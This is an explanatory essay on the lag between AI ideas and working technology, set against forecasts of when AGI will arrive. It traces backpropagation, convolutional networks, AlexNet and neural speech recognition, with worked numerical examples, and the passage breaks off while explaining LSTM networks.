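# How Long AI Ideas Take to Become Working Technology

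## The argument from past delays, and how a delay is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. One argument for a late arrival is that AI still lacks some essential idea, and that earlier ideas in AI took years or decades to become working technology. Whether this argument holds depends on what counts as an idea and which events mark the start and end of the delay.

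### Neural networks, training and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units in layers. The units go by the name of neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results along with one further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed rule, such as "if the sum is below zero, output zero". In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

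y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the fixed rule. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that processes images, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, the early layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Programmers choose the network's layout, but training sets the parameters. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and goes on to the next example. Training the largest models takes billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

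Researchers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. A unit with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so it uses roughly 2,000 FLOP to produce one output. A simple network with a million weights therefore uses about two million FLOP each time it processes an input. Training repeats that calculation for every example and adds the arithmetic needed to work out how to adjust the weights. "Compute" is the total amount of such calculation. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a job.) Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute, data and specialist staff together bring the cost of developing a leading system from scratch to hundreds of millions of dollars.

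In the debate about delays, an "idea" usually means a new way of building or training an AI system. A paradigm is a family of methods that share one basic design. The current paradigm is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and many people who expect AGI to arrive late think it will require a different paradigm.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

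1. AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has found yet.
2. Finding that idea may take a long time.
3. Past AI ideas took years or decades to become mature technology.
4. The next idea will take about as long.
5. Therefore AGI is not near.

Many people who doubt that AGI is close believe that an idea is missing. A press report that Slashdot carried in May 2025 attributed this belief to the AI researcher Nick Frosst and other sceptics, whose reason was that machines struggled with situations unlike those they had encountered before. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that what looks like a single remaining step may turn out to be several. For instance, people learn well from few examples, but there may be no single algorithm that makes this possible in every setting.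 If AGI needs three ideas and each depends on the one before, the total delay is the sum of the three waits.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AGI requires fundamental scientific discoveries, that there is no evidence these are close, and that they "could easily take many decades". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers have always herded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little, and that the field neglected neural networks for decades as a result. This is a reason to expect slow discovery, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how long discovery will take.

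People who hold the historical premise can point to many cases. An often-cited one is the 42 years between the first publication of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012. Some writers turn such cases into a rule. In *The Long Nose of Innovation*, Buxton (2008) held that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. If that is right, an idea first published in 2030 will not matter much before 2040, however good it is.

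Much of the dispute is over whether past delays are a good guide to the next one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, for instance, argues that they are not, because recent ideas were delayed mostly by the need for AI companies to scale up their computing, which the companies have now done.

The conclusion that AGI is not near can hold even if only one of the two waits is long. AGI would arrive in the mid-2040s if a researcher published the missing idea tomorrow and it took twenty years to turn into a working system. It would arrive at about the same time if nobody found the idea until 2045 but engineers needed only a year to build the system. Someone who wants to show that AGI could be near therefore has to either deny that an idea is missing or show that both waits could be short. How short depends on what "near" means, which few versions of the argument specify, though the title of the Forum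 post includes a date.

### Discovery, engineering and adoption

The whole wait has three parts. Discovery time is the wait until somebody finds the missing idea. Engineering time runs from that discovery to a system that works reliably at full scale. Adoption time is the period after that, in which people and firms start using the system. Only discovery and engineering time affect when AGI will exist, because AGI is defined by what a system can do, not by how many people use it. Adoption time affects when AGI would change the way most people work.

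For a method that already exists, four dates mark off these stretches:

- The idea date is the year someone first set the method out in a form a later reader would recognise.
- The demonstration date is the year the method first clearly beat the alternatives on a task people cared about.
- The first product date is the year it first did paid or public work outside the laboratory.
- The mass use date is the year it was in routine use by millions of people or across an industry.

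A lag is the time between two of these dates, and a figure for a lag means little unless both dates are given. None of the lags include discovery time, because it ends at the idea date. Engineering time ends only roughly at the first product date, since companies often sell things that do not yet work reliably.

The computer mouse shows how this works outside AI. In 1961, during a conference session on computer graphics, the engineer Doug Engelbart had the idea that a computer could track a hand's movement using two wheels set at right angles and rolled over a table. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates the first prototype, built by his colleague Bill English, to the autumn of 1964. The team tested it against other pointing devices, including a light pen, a joystick and a device worked with the knee. People were faster and made fewer mistakes with the mouse. The team published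 its report in 1965, so 1965 is the demonstration date. The famous public showing, before more than a thousand people, came in 1968.

The later dates are less certain. Buxton believes that the first computer sold with a mouse was the PERQ-1 workstation of 1980, and that the mouse was everywhere by 1995, with Windows 95. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* gives the Xerox Star of 1981 as the first product and has the mouse in wide use by the mid-1980s. The lag from first product to mass use is therefore 15 years on Buxton's dates and around five on the magazine's, and the lag from idea to mass use is 34 years or about 24. The lag from demonstration to first product is 15 or 16 years on either set of dates, even though the mouse had already beaten its rivals.

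Mass use is hard to measure for AI too. By August 2024, generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) had reached mass use in number of users, but had barely begun to in hours of work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used it that month, but most of them used it seldom, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

### Brooks's four time scales

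In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 1, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds: research, hype, deployment and economic change.

Brooks estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step. After that, major variations on the idea often appear every six months or so. Neural networks are his main example. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had established the type of unit that today's networks still resemble. Networks replaced older methods of image labelling in 2012, and the large language models behind today's chatbots followed about a decade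 later. Brooks calls this sixty years of research, which fits a start in 1960, but counting from 1943 gives nearly eighty. Either figure is several times the ten to twenty years he gives as normal, so neural networks are a better example of the exceptions than of the usual delay.

Hype moves much faster, and Brooks gives no typical length for it. In Brooks's example, no advertising on San Francisco buses mentioned "AI agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in mid-2025. A year later, it was hard to find a bus whose AI advertisements were about anything else. A technology can work without first being hyped, but hype belongs on the list because people mistake its speed for the speed of everything else.

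Deployment at scale starts with a solidly engineered product and ends with mass adoption. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but Brooks estimates that deploying it still takes twenty years or more, because some firms wait to see how it goes for others and some do not want to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991 and was known to every computer science graduate student within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Machines take even longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, very few compared with the number of cars in the city.

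Reshaping an economy takes longest. Brooks estimates that it takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale, with examples including electricity in the home, air transport and container shipping. The delay was somewhat shorter for electric power in factories. Drawing on the work of Paul A. David, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that productivity gains did not appear in the statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The technology worked, but factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people before they saw those gains.

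These are rules of thumb from a long career in robotics, supported by chosen examples and not by a systematic count. The research scale ends with a solid laboratory demonstration, and the deployment scale begins with a solidly engineered product. Brooks gives no number for the work in between, which is a large part of engineering time and the part the argument about AGI depends on most. Brooks's earlier essay *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a case that helps fill this gap. In 1985 Brooks and a French team independently proposed that a robot could correct its map of a building by recognising a place it had already visited. A 1986 paper made the method roughly practical. Hundreds of people then worked on it for twenty years, and it started to be practical in the field about thirty years after the original idea.

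Buxton also gives a figure of twenty years, but for a different period. His figure comes from a report by the computer scientist Butler Lampson on technologies such as local networks and relational databases. About twenty years was typical, and thirty not unusual, from first conception to a billion-dollar industry. Brooks's twenty years run only from finished product to mass adoption. With the ten to twenty years of research included, Brooks's figures imply at least thirty to forty years for a piece of software, not counting the engineering between research and product. Some of the difference comes from the end point, since an industry can earn a billion dollars well before everyone uses its products.

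"It took decades" can therefore support quite different conclusions about AGI. Suppose a researcher publishes the missing idea in 2030. On Brooks's figures, a solid laboratory demonstration follows between 2040 and 2050, and a sceptic who said in 2026 that AGI was not near would have been right. Suppose instead that a company has a finished, reliable AGI product in 2030. Brooks's further twenty years put mass adoption at 2050 or later, and if the economy is reshaped only after fifty years of use at scale, that happens in 2080 at the earliest. Those delays would matter a great deal to workers and firms, but AGI would have existed since 2030. The slow spread of Linux is evidence about the second case and has almost no bearing on the first. When a commenter asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of twenty to fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different"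 mistake, which people had also made about all the earlier technologies in the essay.

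## Backpropagation and convolutional networks, from the 1960s to 2012

Sceptics often cite a 42-year delay between a Finnish student's thesis in 1970 and AlexNet in 2012. AlexNet depended on two old inventions. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight in a network, and convolutional layers let a network detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. Banks were already using the two together to read cheques in the mid-1990s, so turning the idea into a product took less than 42 years. The longer figure includes years when hardly anyone knew about the idea and others when most researchers had lost interest in it.

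### How backpropagation works

To adjust a weight during training, the computer has to calculate how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate of change is a derivative, and the set of derivatives for all the weights is the gradient. A weight in the first layer affects the error only through the layers after it, so calculating its derivative requires the chain rule from calculus. Under this rule, if a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the rate at which b changes with a multiplied by the rate at which c changes with b.

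Take a network with one input x, two hidden units (units that sit between the input and the output) and one output unit. The biases are zero. The hidden units follow the rule "if the sum is below zero, output zero", and the output unit passes on its sum unchanged. The input is x = 2. The weights into the hidden units are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the weights from them to the output are v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1, and the desired output is d = 3. The forward pass gives:

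- h₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- h₂ = 1 × 2 = 2
- y = (3 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = 1
- error E = ½(y − d)² = ½(1 − 3)² = 2

The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of the error is y − d = −2. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error. The chain rule then gives the derivatives for the last layer of weights and for the outputs of the hidden units:

- for v₁: −2 × h₁ = −2
- for v₂: −2 × h₂ = −4
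- for h₁: −2 × v₁ = −6
- for h₂: −2 × v₂ = 2

One more step back leads to the first layer of weights. Both hidden units have positive sums, so the slope of their rule is 1, and the input is 2:

- for w₁: −6 × 1 × 2 = −12
- for w₂: 2 × 1 × 2 = 4

Subtracting one hundredth of each derivative from its weight gives new weights of w₁ = 0.62, w₂ = 0.96, v₁ = 3.02 and v₂ = −0.96. With these, the network's output rises from 1 to about 1.90, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.60.

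Backpropagation takes little computation because each layer reuses the derivatives from the layer after it. An alternative is to change each weight slightly in turn and rerun the network to measure the effect on the error, but a network with n weights would then need n + 1 runs for a single adjustment. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes an estimate by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that a careful calculation of a function and its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, however many variables there are. For a network with 60 million weights, backpropagation therefore needs the equivalent of one or two runs instead of about 60 million.

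### From control theory to neural networks

The backward calculation comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and rockets. An engineer planning a flight can work backwards from its end to find how a change in thrust at each moment would alter the final position. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the method to papers by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, and to a simpler derivation by Stuart Dreyfus in 1962 that used only the chain rule. These engineers were not thinking about neural networks. According to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), people did not generally realise at the time that the method applied to machine learning.

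Researchers building neural networks in those years used units that made backpropagation useless. A unit in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron or Bernard Widrow's ADALINE output 1 if its sum passed a threshold and 0 if it did not. The slope of this rule is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the backward pass multiplies by zero and the first layer gets no signal. Many researchers believed that real neurons worked in this all-or-nothing way. Widrow's team tried for years to train two layers at once. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* quotes an interview in which Widrow said they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

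Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki contained an efficient version of backpropagation that worked for any sequence of calculations. Linnainmaa used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in a computer. According to Griewank, he did not promote it as a way to find gradients with little computation, and he published results from the thesis in English only in 1976. The thesis did not connect the algorithm to neural networks, and very few people read it.

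In about 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Werbos worked out how to train networks with several layers by using units with a smooth response. By his account, his thesis committee was sceptical at first and later objected that the method was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky declined to sponsor the work because biologists held that neurons produce only ones and zeros. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead. He presented a paper on its use in neural networks at a conference in 1981 and published it in 1982. He had the right method and application but no striking result and almost no audience. In 1975 he lent a copy of the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who later admitted that it had disappeared under other papers on a desk.

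David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change makes the error worse even though better settings exist elsewhere. Hinton spent more than a year on a rival method before trying backpropagation over a weekend. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous, though it tested it only on very small problems. One network learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Another learned facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One of its hidden units came to represent which generation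 a person belonged to, although the training data did not include generations. The paper gave a clear explanation of the method and evidence that hidden units could learn useful features, but it did not include a task that anyone outside research cared about.

Very little of the time between 1970 and 1986 was spent trying to make Linnainmaa's method work at scale. The people who knew the algorithm did not need it for neural networks, and most neural network researchers did not learn of the idea until the 1980s. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) adds that David Parker also reinvented the method, and that Rumelhart's group learned of his work only after their own discovery. An earlier start might not have helped much, though. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for the method.

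### What a convolutional layer does

In an ordinary layer, every unit is connected to every input, with a separate weight for each connection. This is wasteful for images because a unit that detects a pen stroke in the top left corner can't detect the same stroke at the bottom right, so the network has to relearn the detector for each position. In a convolutional layer, each unit is connected to only a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group use the same weights.

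Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and each unit applies the same weights, −1 and +1, to two neighbouring pixels. The four units give 0, 0, 1, 0. The single 1 marks the edge where dark turns to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the 1 also moves one place to the left, without any new learning. The outputs of units that share weights form a feature map, and a layer usually has several maps that detect different patterns. Backpropagation still works with shared weights. The derivative for a shared weight is the sum of its derivatives over all the positions where the network uses it.

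In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an early convolutional network called the neocognitron. Inspired by studies of the cat's visual system, it alternated layers that detect features with layers that reduce sensitivity to their exact positions. Fukushima did not have backpropagation, and the neocognitron learned its features without labeled examples, so it could not adjust its early layers to correct errors in the final result.

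Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton before joining AT&T's Bell Laboratories, combined backpropagation with convolutional networks. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a system that read digits from postcodes. Each feature map in its first layer had 576 units, and each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units in a map shared 25 weights and one bias, so the map had only 26 parameters. With separate weights and biases for each unit, it would have had 14,976, and if each unit had also taken input from the full image of 28 by 28 pixels, it would have had 452,160. The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters.

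Having few parameters mattered because labelled images were scarce. A network always does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones. LeCun and colleagues, in the 1998 paper, describe the gap between the two error rates as roughly

k(h/P)^α,

where P is the number of training examples, h measures how complicated a function the network can learn, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving h therefore narrows the gap by as much as doubling the number of examples. Sharing weights lowers h.

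The postcode network trained for about three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and 2,549 printed ones. It misread 3.4% of new digits, which the team believed was as good as any system then available. About a quarter of the test digits were printed, and all the mistakes were on handwritten ones, so the error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. According to Law's *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, the Bell Labs group put the human error rate at 2.5%. Contractors for the Postal Service located the postcode on each envelope and separated its digits before the network processed them, and about half of the network's mistakes came from digits that had been separated badly.

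### Cheque readers in the 1990s

A commercial system can refuse to answer when it is unsure. The 1989 network had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits to bring its error rate down to 1%. If rejections were independent, it would accept all five digits of an American postcode only about 62% of the time (0.91⁵). By 1993, results in the field were somewhat better. A Bell Labs researcher told a newspaper that year that the group's system could read about three-quarters of the handwritten postcodes it received. Postal workers sorted the rest. Law argues that talk of brain-like machines hid how much the networks relied on this human work.

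Convolutional networks had more success reading cheques. By the mid-1990s, banks had started to use a system built around LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 345,308 connections and 60,000 parameters. NCR sold the system as part of its line of cheque readers. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

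That share is hard to reconcile with the figures from 1998. According to the 1998 paper's abstract, the system read several million cheques a day, but according to its introduction, it read millions a month. Americans wrote about 50 billion cheques a year, so 10% would have been nearly 14 million a day. Several million a day would be a few per cent of the total, and several million a month would be well under 1%. If Metz's figure is right, it probably describes a later peak.

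Even by the lowest of these figures, the system was a real product less than ten years after the 1989 network and well over a decade before AlexNet. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial systems for reading text used neural networks trained with backpropagation. They credited this to three changes over the previous decade: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases for problems with a big market, and better learning methods.

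### Why researchers lost interest

Neural networks went out of fashion while banks were still using them. LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, with poor results.

Part of the trouble was that networks with many layers were hard to train. Most units at the time used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The slope of this curve is never more than ¼. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the derivative by one of these slopes and by a weight. If the weights are around 1, ten layers make the derivative at least a million times smaller (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and the first layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this problem of vanishing gradients in 1991.

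Data was also scarce. Caltech 101, a standard computer vision dataset in the 2000s, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, an average of fewer than a hundred per category. A large network can memorise a set of that size.

Meanwhile, researchers had an attractive alternative in the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. Its training problem has no local minima to get stuck in, and its theory was more elegant. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that support vector machines did better than backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, and that the machine learning community "really lost interest" as a result.

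The published record only partly supports this. In the 1998 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, convolutional networks outperformed every other method tested, including support vector machines. Hinton may have been thinking of ordinary networks, or of later results. Support vector machines were easier to use and about as good on small problems, so researchers had little reason to put up with the difficulties of neural networks. Timothy Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, took a course in AI at Princeton in 2008 and got the impression from the lecture and the textbook that neural networks had become a backwater.

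### What changed by 2012

Two changes made deep networks easier to train. One was to replace the sigmoid with the rule from the worked example, "if the sum is below zero, output zero". This rule has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive sum, so it does not shrink the derivative as it passes back through active units. Fukushima had used it in 1969. The other change was to choose the random starting weights more carefully. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of typical size s, its sum will typically be about s√n times as large as a single input. Signals therefore grow from layer to layer if s is well above 1/√n and fade if s is well below it. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule for setting the starting weights that keeps signals roughly steady.

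The data came from ImageNet, a project that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Li wanted labelled photographs of every common kind of object, and calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to choose and label them. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years. The collection came out in 2009 with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, but attracted little attention. To raise interest, Li started an annual contest using 1.4 million of the images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner.

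The computing power came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. GPUs carry out many calculations at once, which suits neural networks much better than the step-by-step design of ordinary processors. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use GPUs for other work. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were among the first to train convolutional networks on GPUs, and in 2011 they won a contest for recognising traffic signs.

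AlexNet followed in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which Understanding AI describes as hundreds of times faster for this purpose than an ordinary processor. The network had eight layers and 60 million parameters. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a system's five best guesses. By this measure, AlexNet was right 85% of the time, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner.

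AlexNet's design was close to that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s. It was barely deeper than LeNet-5, which had seven layers by its designers' count, but it had a thousand times as many parameters. Size therefore explains more of the wait than vanishing gradients do, because a network that large would have been impractical without ImageNet and GPUs. The 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests provide little evidence about whether neural networks could have won earlier, because Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep one. The breakthrough came three years after the dataset became available.

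### How quickly the field switched

Computer vision researchers switched to convolutional networks almost at once, and most entrants in the 2013 ImageNet contest used them. Within months of the win, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and the two students had set up.

Machine learning as a whole took longer. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, compared the topics at the field's two main established conferences with those at a new deep learning conference that LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013. The topics grew steadily more alike over the following decade. Bao and colleagues also followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the older conferences between 2003 and 2012. Those who had been most successful before, or who worked in established teams, were slower to change direction. The study scored how similar each researcher's new papers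 were to their earlier ones on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, papers that scored ten points higher ranked about two percentile points lower in citations, although researchers who kept to their old topics published more. This is a correlation, and the old topics may have been losing popularity anyway.

The four dates for each method are as follows.

| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
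|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 (early 1960s in control theory) | 1989, on postcode digits | mid-1990s, in cheque readers | by 1998, in commercial text readers |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989, on postcode digits | mid-1990s, in cheque readers | by 1998, in cheque readers |

Backpropagation took about 25 years to go from idea to first product, and convolutional networks took about 15. Both took between five and nine years to go from demonstration to first product. The 23 years from the postcode reader to AlexNet were a different kind of delay, because convolutional networks already worked on small images of digits. Applying them to photographs required about a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5 had, and more than a hundred times as many labelled images as the postcode network had used.

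## Speech recognition and machine translation, from statistics to neural networks

By August 2012, shortly before AlexNet won its contest, many people who used speech recognition on their phones were using a neural network. Speech recognition and machine translation had already become products using statistical methods, which had taken more than fifteen years to get from the first papers to the public. Neural networks replaced those methods within about two years of beating them. The two fields therefore look like good evidence that AI ideas can mature quickly, but the strength of that evidence depends on which date is counted as the start.

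### How a hidden Markov model recognises a word

People stretch or shorten the same sound from one sentence to the next, and a recording doesn't mark where one sound ends and another begins. A hidden Markov model deals with this by treating a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each sound. The recogniser cuts the recording into slices 10 milliseconds apart. At each slice the speaker is in one state, then stays there or moves on, with fixed probabilities. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing different noises. The states are called "hidden" because the recording contains only the noises.

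Take the word "so", with one state for the s and one for the o, and suppose that a slice can only be a hiss or a tone. The s state produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with probability 0.1. It lasts for another slice with probability 0.6 and gives way to the o with probability 0.4. The o state produces a hiss with probability 0.2 and a tone with probability 0.8, and lasts for another slice with probability 0.7. The recording is hiss, hiss, tone. The speaker has to start in s and finish in o, which leaves two possible paths:

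- s, s, o: 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.156
- s, o, o: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.040

Together they give "so" a probability of about 0.196. The word "oh" has only the second state, and its probability is 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.2) × (0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.016. On the sound alone, "so" is about 12 times as likely as "oh".

The recogniser also takes account of which words tend to follow one another. It chooses the words W that maximise

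P(sound | W) × P(W),

where the second term comes from a language model, a table of how often words occur in a given order. If the words just before made "oh" 20 times as likely as "so", the recogniser would choose "oh" after all.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm can train such a model without anyone marking the sounds by hand. It starts from rough probabilities, uses them to estimate which state produced each slice, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call the algorithm's introduction the biggest single advance in the field. In a real system each slice is a list of numbers, and a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell curves) gives the probability of that list in each state.

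### From the 1970s to dictation software

According to the magazine *Speech Technology*, James Baker brought hidden Markov models to speech recognition, using mathematics he had learned at IDA, a research centre in Princeton. He built the DRAGON system with Janet Baker at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* dates it to 1974. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group built a research dictation system using the same approach. *Automatic speech recognition*, a history of the field by the transcription company Sonix, credits the group with adding language models that predicted each word from the previous two.

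Many experts disliked the idea. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Baker co-wrote, reports that linguists knew no natural language followed such simple rules, and that AI researchers doubted such a simple model could represent meaning or grammar. Supporters replied that the model only had to be a useful approximation. In 1976, Baker's co-author Raj Reddy predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech was possible within ten years, which proved too optimistic. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, the first system to recognise speakers it had not been trained on, appeared in 1987.

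Baker's company took 15 years to develop the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Its algorithms were no more accurate than other people's. The company wanted the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, so it kept simplifying the methods while the computers improved. By the late 1990s, dictation programs had vocabularies so large that users could not tell which rare words were missing. Companies later introduced commercially successful telephone services that understood speech.

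### Neural networks inside the old recogniser

A neural network can do the job of the Gaussian mixtures. It takes in several neighbouring slices and outputs the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × p(sound) / P(state).

p(sound) is the same for every state, so it does not affect the choice. Engineers only have to divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is. If the network gives 0.5 to a state that accounts for 10% of all slices and 0.4 to one that accounts for 2%, the results are 5 and 20, so the rarer state fits the sound better. The language model and the search through possible sentences can stay as they are.

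Researchers were building hybrids of this kind by about 1990. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, dates the first proofs of concept for neural speech recognition to the late 1980s and says a "20-year dry-spell" followed. Geoffrey Hinton co-authored one of those early papers. According to Hinton and colleagues, the hybrids had a single hidden layer because neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data. The hybrids worked, but not well enough to replace Gaussian mixtures, which had been refined for years.

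Interest returned in 2009, when Hinton's group in Toronto had success with deep networks on TIMIT, a small benchmark. The group first trained each layer to model the sound without labels, a step called pretraining, and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. A six-layer network of this type got 22.4% of speech sounds wrong. A highly tuned conventional system got 21.7% wrong, so the TIMIT results alone did not show that deep networks were better.

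A clearer one came from Microsoft. George Dahl, an intern from Toronto, helped a team there to apply deep networks to recordings of people using Bing voice search. The network got 69.6% of sentences entirely right, against 63.8% for the old method. Dong Yu presented the work to colleagues in Beijing in October 2010, and they scaled it up together. By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had enough results to write a joint paper, which reported these error rates:

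| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

At Google, a neural network outperformed the older speech recognition system despite training on less speech. On Switchboard, a conventional system needed 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording to match a neural network that used 309 hours and one pass.

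The Switchboard experiments also suggest that the hybrids of 1990 lacked depth. A network with one hidden layer and 45 million parameters had an error rate of 25.7%, only slightly better than the Gaussian mixtures. Seven layers with the same number of parameters reduced it to 19.6%. Pretraining, which had revived the field, changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) concludes that the modern systems were quite similar to much older ones, with more computing power. But even with modern data and computing power, the single-layer design would have been only a modest improvement. The large improvement required deeper networks, which the computers of 1990 were not powerful enough to train.

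Products followed almost at once. On June 14, 2012, Microsoft added deep networks to a service that makes audio and video searchable. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) describes it as the first commercial product of its kind. By August, Google was using deep networks for speech recognition on Android phones.

Google's existing recogniser hastened the switch to neural networks. It had already transcribed and aligned the 5,870 hours of speech used to train the new network, and recordings from the live service provided a realistic test. The main obstacle was processing speed, since a deep network uses nearly all its parameters on every slice of audio. One system took 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech, too slow for a live service. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using fast instructions already available on ordinary processors reduced this to 0.21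 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

### LSTM networks, from 1997 to voice search

The 2012 networks took a fixed window of sound as input. A recurrent network instead passes its hidden values from each time step to the next, so earlier sounds can affect how it processes later ones. Training one requires sending derivatives back through every step, and they vanish along the way, as they do in a network with many layers.

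Sepp Hochreiter, who had analysed that problem in 1991, and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It adds a memory cell c to each unit. In the version now in common use, the cell changes at each step by the rule

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ,

where g is the new information and the "gates" f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input. If f is 0.99, the cell still holds 37% of its old value after 100 steps, or a full second of speech. If f were 0.5, practically nothing would be left.

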